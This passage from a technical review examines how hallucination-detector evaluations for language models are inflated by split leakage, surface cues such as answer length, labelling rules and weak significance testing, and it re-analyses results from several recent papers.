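Sharma and colleagues report that HARP's released code splits data by answer, which can put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. Their reruns with Qwen are consistent with this. One run of the released script came within 3.5 points of HARP's published AUROC on each dataset and was 0.2 points higher on average, while five-run averages with a question-level split were between 4 and 16 points below the published figures. With LLaMA, HARP fell 1.0 to 4.8 points short of its published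 AUROCs even with the released split, and Sharma and colleagues have not found the cause. They add that ACT-ViT splits responses in a similar way, which causes the same overlap whenever a dataset has several responses per question.

### Comparing responses to the same question

A question-level split does not stop a detector from winning pairs by recognising hard questions. Within-question AUROC does, because it counts only pairs of responses to the same question. Let $H_q$ be the hallucinated responses to question $q$, $C_q$ the correct ones, and $s_i$ the detector's score for response $i$. Then

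$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_q\sum_{i\in H_q}\sum_{j\in C_q}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[s_i=s_j]\right)}{\sum_q |H_q|\,|C_q|}.$$

Questions with only correct or only hallucinated responses contribute no pairs. The hypothetical detector above gives every response to a question the same score, so it ties every pair and gets 0.5, although its ordinary AUROC is 0.90.

On TruthfulQA, HARP's AUROC fell from 77.54 to 67.84 per cent with Qwen, and from 79.58 to 67.78 per cent with LLaMA, when measured within questions. The drops for LOTUS and ACT-ViT were smaller, between 5.6 and 6.9 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that differences between questions account for more of HARP's performance on this dataset than of the other two detectors'. On TyDiQA-GP, however, HARP's within-question AUROC was slightly higher than its ordinary AUROC with both models.

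All these figures come from the question-level split, so HARP's drop on TruthfulQA is not a sign of leakage. Recognising hard questions that were not in the training data is a real ability. It helps a user decide which answers to check, but not which of several answers to the same question is right.

Kirin found the opposite pattern with the looped model from an earlier section. On 1,164 logic questions, a probe used the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer to predict whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.683. A classifier that used the model's confidence in those tokens and six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, scored 0.681. But on the 73 held-out pairs of answers to the same question, the probe scored 0.740 and the classifier 0.52. The probe was detecting something about the individual answers that did not show in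 the ordinary AUROCs.

The probe may have been detecting how early an answer reached its conclusion. Across all 237 such pairs, it ranked the correct answer higher 76 per cent of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, and only 52 per cent of the time otherwise. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result.

Within-question AUROC is usually less precise than ordinary AUROC because it uses only questions with mixed results. Sharma and colleagues had between about 1,700 and 2,100 pairs per run on TruthfulQA, but many pairs can come from the same question. A question with five correct and five hallucinated responses supplies 25. HARP's within-question AUROC with LLaMA had a standard deviation of 8 points over five runs. Kirin's 73 pairs came from 43 questions, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.636 to 0.831.

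The within-question AUROC also can't replace a question-level split. Sharma and colleagues sampled at a low temperature from only the five most likely tokens at each step, so the ten responses to a question probably include near-copies. Under an answer-level split, a probe could memorise that a particular answer to a question is wrong and then recognise the same answer in the test set, which would raise the within-question AUROC as well.

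### Shared people and documents

Keeping all the responses to a question together is not enough to prevent leakage if different questions have something in common. ScientistQA, a benchmark in which a language model decides which of two scientists fits a description, has several questions about the same person. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared a split that keeps all the questions about a person together with one that assigns each question at random.

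They tested two detectors. Their own, the perturbation detector, removes the phrase that most influences the model's choice between the two candidates, then measures how the remaining phrases affect that choice. The other is a small neural network trained on hidden states, modelled on Aiersilan's probe. These are the AUROCs, with "known" for the questions whose facts the language model could recall when asked separately:

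| Model and questions | Perturbation, by person | Perturbation, random | Neural network, by person | Neural network, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama, all | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| Mistral, known | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral, all | 0.739 | 0.789 | 0.585 | 0.788 |
| Qwen, known | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Qwen, all | 0.720 | 0.768 | 0.565 | 0.783 |

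When Tong and colleagues used different people in the training and test data, their perturbation detector's AUROC was 14 to 17 points higher than the neural network's. Under the random split, its lead was never more than 2.4 points, and it was behind in two of the six cases. Leakage hid the perturbation detector's gain because the random split raised its AUROC by only 0.9 to 5.0 points, compared with 13.9 to 21.8 for the neural network.

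The perturbation detector also uses hidden states, but it may be less able to memorise people because it compresses those states to a few components and passes them to a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The results by person come from five-fold cross-validation and the others from single test splits, so the evaluation method changed along with the assignment of people. The text beside the table gives somewhat different figures for the neural network with Llama (rises of 17.4 and 16.4 points, where the table implies 13.9 and 18.2). According to the text, the comparison was also not completed for Mistral and Qwen, though the table has results for both. Still, discrepancies of that kind are far too small to explain these rises, which come from a different team and dataset than the LOTUS experiment.

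Shared documents had a smaller effect in Wang (2026), *Confidently Wrong*, a study of probes for financial questions. One of its two datasets, TAT-QA, has 1,138 usable questions about 278 source documents, mostly tables and short text from companies' annual reports. Wang found that splitting the questions at random inflated AUROC by up to three points, and therefore kept all the questions about a document in the same fold. Three points could have mattered because, on TAT-QA, the probe and a classifier built from the model's own confidence signals were too close to separate statistically.

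The overlap was probably almost as complete as in the LOTUS experiment. There are about four questions per document, and four-fifths of the questions are in training, so a test question from a four-question document has a 99 per cent chance of sharing that document with a training question. The effect was probably smaller because questions about the same document can have different labels. A model that gets one question about a balance sheet wrong may well get the next one right, so recognising the document reveals less about the label than recognising the question.

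A researcher can estimate how well a shared question, person or document predicts whether a response is hallucinated, without using hidden states. They score each test response by the share of training responses from the same group that are hallucinated, then compute the AUROC of those scores. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that a detector could gain a lot from recognising the group. An AUROC near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, because a detector might still memorise individual answers within a group.

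### Mirrored pairs

Leakage can also push a score below chance. NQ-Swap is a dataset of questions with supporting passages. Each example has two versions, one with the right answer in the passage and one with that answer replaced by a different name of the same type. Yen (2026, *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*) trained probes to tell from the hidden state which version a model had read.

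When Yen split the 852 versions at random, many test items had a near-copy in the training data with the opposite label. A probe that memorised the training items would tend to mislabel those test items. At layer 8, the probe's held-out accuracy was 0.244, where guessing would give about 0.5. When Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split, the accuracy was 0.56.

An accuracy of 0.244 is so odd that a researcher would probably look for a mistake. A ten-point drop at a good layer would be harder to spot, and the researcher might choose a worse layer because of it. Yen concludes that held-out accuracy from such a split is useless for choosing a layer. But accuracy on a clean split did not identify the best layer for Yen's purpose either. Yen wanted the probe to detect a related error in another task, where a model rewrites a passage as separate claims and silently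 corrects a date. Accuracy on clean NQ-Swap splits was higher at layer 20 than at layer 28 (0.88 against 0.82), but on one test of the other task, layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.98 and layer 20 only 0.63.

The same could happen outside hallucination detection. A dataset for detecting machine-written text might pair a human essay with a machine-written one on the same topic. If a random split put one in the training set and the other in the test set, a detector that relied on the topic would tend to mislabel the test essay. If the dataset instead had ten machine-written essays on one topic and ten human essays on another, recognising the topic would help the detector. Leakage can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on whether related items tend to have the same label.

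### Deciding what to keep together

Kirin reports making this mistake in an earlier paper on the same looped model. Kirin built several examples from each source item and split them at random, so some training examples came from the same items as test examples. Kirin calls this group leakage, a term credited to Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), and says that it inflated the earlier results, along with a separate error in the order of the candidate answers given to the probe.

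Researchers can prevent this leakage by deciding which items belong together and keeping each group on one side of the split. ScientistQA needs grouping by person, because a question-level split still puts the same people on both sides. Any cross-validation inside the training data needs the same groups, or the researcher will choose settings that help the detector recognise familiar items. Kirin chose the correctness probe's settings by cross-validation grouped by question. Wang also used the groups to estimate uncertainty, by resampling whole documents in the bootstrap.

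The right group to split by depends on how people will use the detector. An answer-level split is a fair test for a company that labels some of its assistant's answers to a fixed list of common questions, then uses a detector on later answers to the same questions. An analyst who has checked three answers about an annual report could reasonably use them to judge a fourth. Leakage occurs when the evaluation supplies information that the user won't have, and papers that present a general hallucination detector usually imply that it will work on new questions.

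Grouping also relies on correct identifiers. Kirin's newer paper checks in code that no question contributes answers to both training and test data, but one of its earlier versions reported a result from a split in which 195 mathematics items had crossed between the two. Their identifiers came from row numbers, which different parts of the dataset reused. The probe, which picks the best of several candidate answers, had an accuracy of 0.669 on that split and 0.627 without the 195 items. Leakage may not account for the whole difference, because removing the items also changed the test data, and a new way of scoring ties may have lowered the second figure by up to one percentage point.

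## Labels that can be guessed from the text alone

A detector can exploit a cue that runs through the whole benchmark even when related questions are kept on one side of a split. If hallucinated answers are longer than correct ones throughout the data, a detector can learn from the training questions that long answers are usually hallucinated, then apply this to the test questions. Its AUROC will be high on every split but will fall when a user applies the detector to responses whose length is unrelated to their truth.

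Researchers can test whether labels can be guessed from the text alone with a surface baseline, a classifier that uses only simple features of the text, such as length or word overlap. A probe can use the same features, because hidden states also encode length and wording. If the surface baseline has an AUROC of 0.80, a probe that scores 0.82 may have learned almost nothing about hallucination.

### Six features of an answer

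Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built a surface baseline by fitting a logistic regression to six features of the answer: the number of negative words, whether the answer starts with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, the average word length and how often words repeat. The baseline does not use the question. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, always keeping both answers to a question in the same fold.

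They began with the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of 790 questions. The six features reached an AUROC of 0.715. Negation mattered most, and removing its two features lowered the AUROC to 0.592. Many of the questions concern popular misconceptions, so a true answer often begins by denying something. But a detector that relies on negation will do badly on questions where the true answer is a plain positive statement.

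Labels were much easier to guess in HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones written by a language model. The six features reached 0.973, mainly because the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark built in a similar way, the six features reached 0.821, and word count alone reached 0.710. Other benchmarks had hardly any of this problem. The score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, was 0.509.

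Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether detectors use these cues. They wrote 131 new questions on the same kinds of misconceptions and reversed the cues, so that the false answers were longer and contained negation and hedging, while the true ones were short positive statements. They then trained logistic regressions on the internal representations of nine models, using TruthfulQA as the training data. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier picked the true answer on the new questions only 26.7 per cent of the time, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It had evidently learned to prefer answers that looked like TruthfulQA's correct ones.

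They repeated the training on a cleaned subset of TruthfulQA. A program created the subset by repeatedly removing the pair that most reinforced the cues, then restoring any pair that didn't raise the baseline's AUROC above 0.53. The baseline's AUROC on the remaining 476 pairs was 0.528. Accuracy on the reversed questions rose to 45.0 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 24.2 per cent after training on random subsets of the same size. Accuracy rose for eight of the nine models, and the change was statistically significant for five. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers, cleaning made no significant difference for any model.

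The reversed questions are an extreme case, since a language model wrote them with instructions to defeat these six features. The results, including the 0.715 for TruthfulQA, are for answers that came with the benchmark. The detectors in the LOTUS and HaloScope experiments judged responses that a model had generated, so the 0.715 doesn't apply directly to those responses. They can have their own surface cues, which need a separate check.

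### An overlap score that uses the answer key

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue in PARALLAX that surface cues explain much of the apparent progress in detecting hallucinations. They used six datasets and twelve models, but ran the full set of 22 detectors only on Llama-3.3-70B. They report that the prompts in four of the datasets contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer. A detector that reads the model's hidden states on such a prompt may be responding to the wording of the answers rather than to any sign of hallucination.

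Their surface baseline is a word-overlap score, which they define as

$$s=\cos\left(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\right),$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. The tfidf function turns a text into a list of word weights, with rare words counting for more. The cosine is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that this score has an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval.

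The definition can't produce that result. It gives one number per question, so a question's correct and hallucinated answers get the same score. If every question contributes one answer of each kind, the two classes have identical sets of scores and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu must have computed something else, perhaps the similarity between each answer and the reference. But where the correct answer *is* the reference, that similarity would be 1 for every correct answer, and the AUROC would be close to 1. They describe both MedHallu and TruthfulQA as sets of reference pairs, yet report AUROCs of only 0.71 and 0.69 on them.

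Any score that uses the reference answer also has the answer key, which a detector never has. A high AUROC for such a score shows that correct and hallucinated answers are worded differently. It doesn't show that someone who sees a single answer could guess its label. The six features can show this because they come from one answer at a time:

| Dataset | Overlap score | Six surface features |
|---|---|---|
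| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.715 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.971 (on the part taken from HaluEval QA) |

So the main claim about HaluEval holds up despite the faulty definition. PARALLAX's claim about HaluBench is harder to support. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as one of two datasets free of the problem and describe the overlap score as close to 0.5 on both, but their results table gives 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for the other dataset, RAGTruth. Namjoo and colleagues also found that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test items are copies of HaluEval QA items, with the original labels.

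This weakens PARALLAX's main positive result, that two supervised probes reach 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B, because much of that score may come from answer length. The probes are SAPLMA and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, DRIFT, a logistic regression on the differences between hidden states at four layers. When they trained DRIFT on one dataset and tested it on another, the highest AUROC by far was 0.725, from HaluEval to HaluBench, a pattern that would arise if those two datasets shared items.

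Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that answers in the prompt inflate AUROC by up to 43 points, but they don't show how they got this figure. The closest match in their tables is on MedHallu, where a combination of four detectors beat the best single one by 43.1 points, but that doesn't compare results with and without answers in the prompt. In their one direct test, DRIFT's score on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model generated its own responses. New responses also need new labels and may contain subtler errors, so removing the answers may not explain the whole 34-point drop. The tables are also inconsistent in places. For example, DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in one and 0.89 in another.

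They flag a detector as exploiting the text if its AUROC is within five points of the overlap score's. This test is rough because two detectors can have the same AUROC for different reasons. A more informative test is to add the detector's score to a classifier that already has the surface features and measure the rise in AUROC, as Kirin did with answer length and the model's confidence.

### Task type in RAGTruth

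A detector can also guess an item's label from its source. RAGTruth contains responses from six language models on three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from JSON data. The hallucinations occurred naturally, and human annotators labelled the responses. But the models hallucinate far more often when describing businesses, so a detector can score well by recognising that task.

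Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested a rule that calls every business description hallucinated and everything else correct. For a yes-or-no rule like this,

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12\,(1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}),$$

where TPR is the share of hallucinated responses that the rule flags and FPR is the share of correct ones it flags. The test set for LLaMA-2-7B has 150 responses per task. Of these, 123 business descriptions, 52 answers and 51 summaries contain hallucinations. The rule therefore flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses and 27 of the 224 correct ones, which gives ½(1 + 0.544 − 0.121), or 0.712.

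That is close to the published results for real detectors on the same data. SAPLMA scored 0.704 and semantic entropy probes 0.714. ReDeEP, which compares a model's use of the retrieved passages with its use of what it learned in training, scored 0.733 and 0.746 in its two versions. Within single tasks, the 0.733 version scored 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. A probe can easily detect the task, since a logistic regression on the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B identified the JSON prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

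Some ability to detect hallucinations remained within tasks. Logistic regression on the hidden states, which scored 0.795 overall, scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on each task, with a standard error of about five points. It beat ReDeEP on all three tasks, but Dubanowska and colleagues report the result from its best layer, which favours their probe somewhat. *RAGTruth* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, avoided the problem by reporting each task separately, as Dubanowska and colleagues point out. Later papers often reported only the combined figure.

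ReDeEP also depends heavily on settings chosen for each dataset. With LLaMA-3-8B, it scored 0.622 on Dolly, a second dataset, with settings tuned there, and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, using Dolly's settings lowered its score by only 3.1 points. A user with a new kind of data and no labels to tune on could therefore get a detector no better than guessing.

Dubanowska and colleagues found that no detector trained on RAGTruth did much better than chance on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The five overall AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, but some of these figures may be too low. In several results for logistic regression and random forests, the AUROC equals the average recall of the two classes, which happens when AUROC is computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. A classifier that ranks the responses well may then still get 0.5 if its threshold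 doesn't suit the new data.

### Two incompatible results on RAGTruth

In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all their detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call it an unsolved benchmark. That range isn't quite accurate, because their own results include a 0.39 and a 0.78. Rathmayr and colleagues report 0.879 to 0.894 on the same benchmark for a logistic regression on hidden states, used on its own. The most similar probes in PARALLAX, SAPLMA and DRIFT, scored 0.46 and 0.47.

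A small test set can't explain a difference of 40 points. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 responses and describe holding out a fifth of them, or 100, for testing. With about 31 hallucinated responses among those 100, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.5 is about six points.

The amount of training data probably explains part of the difference. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses, while PARALLAX's split leaves 400 for training. DRIFT has 49,164 features, so it could easily overfit such a small set. In a separate experiment with 5,000 responses, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored between 0.733 and 0.803 in cross-validation, though the settings also differed. Dubanowska and colleagues had at most about 2,500 training responses from LLaMA-2-7B and still reached 0.795 overall. Performance seems to fall with less data but stay above chance. Response length, which needs no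 training, has an AUROC of 0.664 on Rathmayr and colleagues' test set.

Another possible explanation is that Rathmayr and colleagues' figure is too high because it pools six generators with very different hallucination rates. A probe can win many pairs by recognising which generator wrote each response. These are the results for their best probe:

| Generator | Hallucinated, per cent | Probe AUROC |
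|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3 | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2 | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0 | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0 | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8 | 0.886 |
| Average of the six | | 0.857 |
| All responses pooled | 34.9 | 0.894 |

Pooling the generators added 3.7 points, and pooling the three tasks added about as much (the average over tasks was 0.859). Neither the average over generators nor the average over tasks removes both advantages, because the results for each generator still mix tasks and the results for each task still mix generators.

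A response's generator and task together reveal a lot about its label. Dubanowska and colleagues list the hallucination rate on each task for five of the six generators, and the rates range from 4 per cent, for GPT-4 answering questions, to 95 per cent, for Llama-2-13B describing businesses. A rule that scored every response by the rate for its generator and task, ignoring what the response claims, would have an AUROC of about 0.84 over the five generators if each combination had the same number of responses. No one has tested whether Rathmayr and colleagues' probe recognises generators, but the task can be identified from hidden states.

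The fairest figure would therefore be an average over single combinations of generator and task. Rathmayr and colleagues don't report this average, but it would probably be below 0.857. Dubanowska and colleagues report figures of this kind for LLaMA-2-7B, from 0.64 to 0.69, but their probe read only the last token. Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging over all the response's tokens beat reading a single one by at least seven points. When they compared only responses of similar length, their probe's pooled AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the result.

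The choice of model also seems unlikely to explain the conflict. Rathmayr and colleagues used observer models, which read responses they had not written. PARALLAX doesn't make clear whose responses its models read, but Llama-3.3-70B is not one of RAGTruth's six generators, so it was also an observer if it read the benchmark's responses. If it wrote new ones instead, the human labels didn't apply to them, and we can learn little from the AUROCs about detecting hallucinations.

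To test whether their probe needs training data from the generator whose output it classifies, Rathmayr and colleagues left each generator out of training in turn. In one version they also kept the test prompts out of the training data. In that version the average AUROC changed by 0.3 points, and no generator's changed by more than 1.8. The probe can therefore classify output from a generator it was not trained on, at least among these six. Style may still help it, because when Llama-2-7B is left out, the two larger Llama-2 models are still in the training data.

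Response length could explain the transfer to HaluEval QA that they offer as further support. Probes trained only on RAGTruth scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on HaluEval QA, and three of the four scored higher there than on RAGTruth itself. Longer responses are more often hallucinated in both datasets, and hallucinated answers in HaluEval QA are almost five times as long as correct ones, so a probe that had learned only to prefer short responses would also transfer well. The RAGTruth probes scored between 0.643 and 0.704 on HaluEval's summaries.

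PARALLAX's result is the less credible of the two. Its supervised probe predicted the labels less well than response length did, on a benchmark where much of the label can be predicted from the task alone. This suggests a fault in the experiment or an unusual sample of items, rather than a limit on what hidden states contain. Rathmayr and colleagues show that probes can detect unsupported claims well above chance, but 0.894 overstates how well probes do this among responses from one model on one task.

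### When the labelling rule favours short answers

The rule that decides which responses count as hallucinated can create a surface cue even when the responses come straight from a model. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common rule that labels a response correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is at least 0.3. In the version tested, the score combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, in order, with the share of the response's words that come from the reference, so extra words lower it. If the reference has two words and a response of $L$ words contains both in order, the score is $4/(L+2)$. A correct response therefore passes at eleven words, with a score of 0.31, but is labeled hallucinated at twelve, with a score of 0.29.

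The study scored the same detectors against these labels and against labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each response meant the same as the reference. It used two models and three sets of questions. These are the results on NQ-Open when the prompt gave the models no example answers:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
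| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |

EigenScore, the score that the INSIDE detector uses, lost 13 points with Llama and 20 with Mistral. With Llama, it led semantic entropy by 3.8 points under ROUGE labels and trailed it by 5.6 under labels from a language model judge. The responses and scores were the same in both comparisons, so the choice of labels alone determined whether a paper introducing EigenScore would have reported a gain or a loss. More seeds or cleaner splits would not have revealed that the result depended on the labels.

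The study's headline figure overstates the drop in perplexity's AUROC with Mistral. The reported 45.9 per cent is the 26.8-point difference divided by the lower AUROC, and dividing by the original AUROC gives 31 per cent. ROUGE labels didn't always give detectors higher scores. On TriviaQA with Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy both scored about six points higher with the judge's labels.

Length seems to explain much of EigenScore's loss. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with response length for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so a labelling rule that penalises long responses raises its measured performance. When the prompt included five example answers to show the expected format, most detectors' results differed less between the two sets of labels. EigenScore's average loss with Llama over the three datasets fell from 7.7 points to 1.4.

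The judge's labels were imperfect, but closer to human annotators' labels than ROUGE's were. On 200 of Mistral's responses to NQ-Open, agreement with the annotators was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE, where 0 is typically the level expected by chance. The researchers deliberately included many responses on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would do better on a random sample.

Even with the judge's labels, length did about as well as EigenScore and semantic entropy. The study tried three length baselines: the length of one response, and the average and standard deviation of the lengths of several sampled responses. With example answers in the prompt, the standard deviation had an average AUROC of 0.751 for Llama, compared with 0.747 for EigenScore and 0.773 for semantic entropy. For Mistral, the average length did best of the three, at 0.713, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore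 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Choosing the better length statistic for each model slightly favours the baseline.

These last results may reflect a real tendency of models to write more when they are wrong, rather than an artefact, and a user can legitimately take advantage of that. But a user who can get 0.75 by counting words has little reason to compute EigenScore.

### Dates in membership inference

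The same problem has occurred in membership inference, the task of telling whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers often don't know exactly what a model was trained on, so some have used older texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members. A method can then succeed by recognising recent events. If 60 per cent of the non-members mention a date after the training cut-off and no members do, a rule that looks only for such dates has an AUROC of ½(1 + 0.6), or 0.80.

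In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested classifiers that look for dates or characteristic words and never query the language model. These classifiers matched or beat the published methods on the datasets they examined. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 with a classifier that uses only the words in each text. Because these classifiers get no information from the model, their success shows that the texts in its training data already differed from the texts outside it.

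## Testing a gain over repeated splits

A new detector's gain over an older one may be due to chance, even when both are tuned equally and tested on a clean question-level split, and the gain is larger than any surface cue can explain. A different draw of training and test questions might have favored the older detector. Researchers can check this by running both detectors on several splits and comparing the average gain with how much the gain varies between splits.

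### Differences on shared splits

Suppose a researcher runs two detectors on the same five splits and gets these AUROCs, in per cent:

| Split | Older detector | New detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 76.9 | 1.9 |
| Mean | 80.0 | 82.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

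A typical results table would show 80.0 ± 3.8 and 82.0 ± 3.8, and most readers would conclude that nobody can tell which detector is better. But the new detector is about two points ahead on every split. An easy test set raises both AUROCs, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared luck. In general, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$s_d=\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1 s_2},$$

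where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two detectors' standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results across splits. In this example $\rho$ is above 0.99, so almost all the variation cancels.

Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap and their errors are independent. Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark, which tests 16 detectors with one procedure, gives bootstrap intervals for some of its results with Llama-3.2-3B. On HaluEval QA, a neural network called MIND scored 86.6 (interval 84.0 to 89.0) and SAPLMA scored 81.9 (79.1 to 84.4). These intervals overlap, but each implies a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 1.9 points, and MIND's lead of 4.7 points is 2.5 times that. Both detectors scored the same responses, so their errors are probably correlated, which would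 make the evidence for a difference stronger.

### DeLong's test for one test set

The usual test of a gain in AUROC on a single test set comes from *Comparing the Areas under Two or More Correlated Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988). The test computes the share of correct responses that each hallucinated response outscores, and the share of hallucinated responses that outscore each correct response, counting ties as half. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC.

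Do this for both detectors and subtract the older detector's shares from the new one's. This gives a difference $v_i$ for each of the $m$ hallucinated responses and $w_j$ for each of the $n$ correct ones. The average of the $v_i$ is the gain $D$, and the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{D}{\sqrt{S_v^2/m+S_w^2/n}},$$

where $S_v^2$ and $S_w^2$ are the sample variances of the differences. A gain is significant at the 5 per cent level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The test takes account of the correlation between the detectors because it uses differences for individual responses.

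The example with six responses from the first section shows the arithmetic. Raising the lowest hallucinated score from 0.4 to 0.65 raised the AUROC from 0.833 to 0.944. If the two sets of scores came from two detectors, the $v_i$ would be 0, 0 and 1/3, and the $w_j$ would be 1/3, 0 and 0. Both sample variances are 1/27, so the standard error is 0.157 and $z$ is 0.71. The 11-point gain is not significant. (Nobody should use the test on so few responses, because it relies on a normal approximation.)

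In a more realistic case, the AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.82 with 100 responses of each kind, and each AUROC has a standard error of about three points. The gain would have a standard error of 4.4 points if the errors were independent and 1.4 points if their correlation were 0.9. In the second case $z$ is 1.4, so the gain still isn't significant. Even with that correlation, a researcher would need nearly 400 responses of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true two-point gain.

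DeLong's test assumes independent responses. If the test set has several responses per question, the researcher can instead bootstrap the difference at the question level. Both methods compare only the two detectors as trained, so they don't measure how the gain might change if the detectors were retrained on other questions.

### Repeated splits overlap

Repeated splits include the effect of retraining, but they aren't independent experiments. If each split uses three quarters of the questions for training, any two training sets share about 75 per cent of their questions, and any two test sets about 25 per cent. An ordinary t-test assumes independence and divides the variance of the differences by the number of splits $J$, so a researcher could make almost any gain significant by drawing more splits of the same data.

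Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a simple correction:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J}+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, and $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the sizes of the test and training sets. The ordinary test has only $1/J$ under the root.

The extra term comes from correlation between the runs. The formula for correlated runs from an earlier section gives their average a variance of $\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{J}\right)$, where $r$ is the correlation between any two runs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each. Correlated runs also resemble one another, so the variance that the researcher observes among them is on average only $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

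$$\frac1J+\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

Nadeau and Bengio approximate $r$ by the share of the data in the test set, which turns the second term into $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$. This is reasonable when a detector's performance depends mainly on how many questions it trained on, so that results from different runs are similar because their test sets overlap. The correlation may be different for a detector that depends heavily on which questions it trained on.

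With a quarter of the data in the test set, the ratio is 1/3. The table shows how large a gain must be to reach significance at the 5 per cent level, as a multiple of the standard deviation of the difference:

| Splits | Critical value of $t$ | Gain needed, uncorrected | Gain needed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 1.49 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 | 1.24 |
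| 100 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 1.16 |

Going from five splits to ten helps a good deal, mostly because the critical value falls. Beyond about thirty, more splits add little, and only more questions would make the comparison much more precise.

### LOTUS against ACT-ViT

Sharma and colleagues ran LOTUS and ACT-ViT on the same five question-level splits but report no significance test. The $t$ values below were calculated for this report from their published means and standard deviations, using the formulas above.

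With Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, LOTUS leads by 2.43 points, and the standard deviations are 0.89 and 1.01. The paper doesn't give the difference on each split, so the calculation has to assume a correlation. With a correlation of zero, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.35. The ordinary $t$ is then $2.43/(1.35\sqrt{0.2})$, or 4.0, and the corrected one is $2.43/(1.35\sqrt{0.533})$, or 2.5. The critical value is 2.78, so the lead passes the ordinary test and fails the corrected one. These are the results for all eight settings:

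| Model and dataset | LOTUS minus ACT-ViT | Ordinary $t$ | Corrected $t$ | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −15.7 to 16.0 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 2.43 | 4.0 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 5.2 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | −1.08 | −8.1 | −5.0 | −1.7 to −0.5 |
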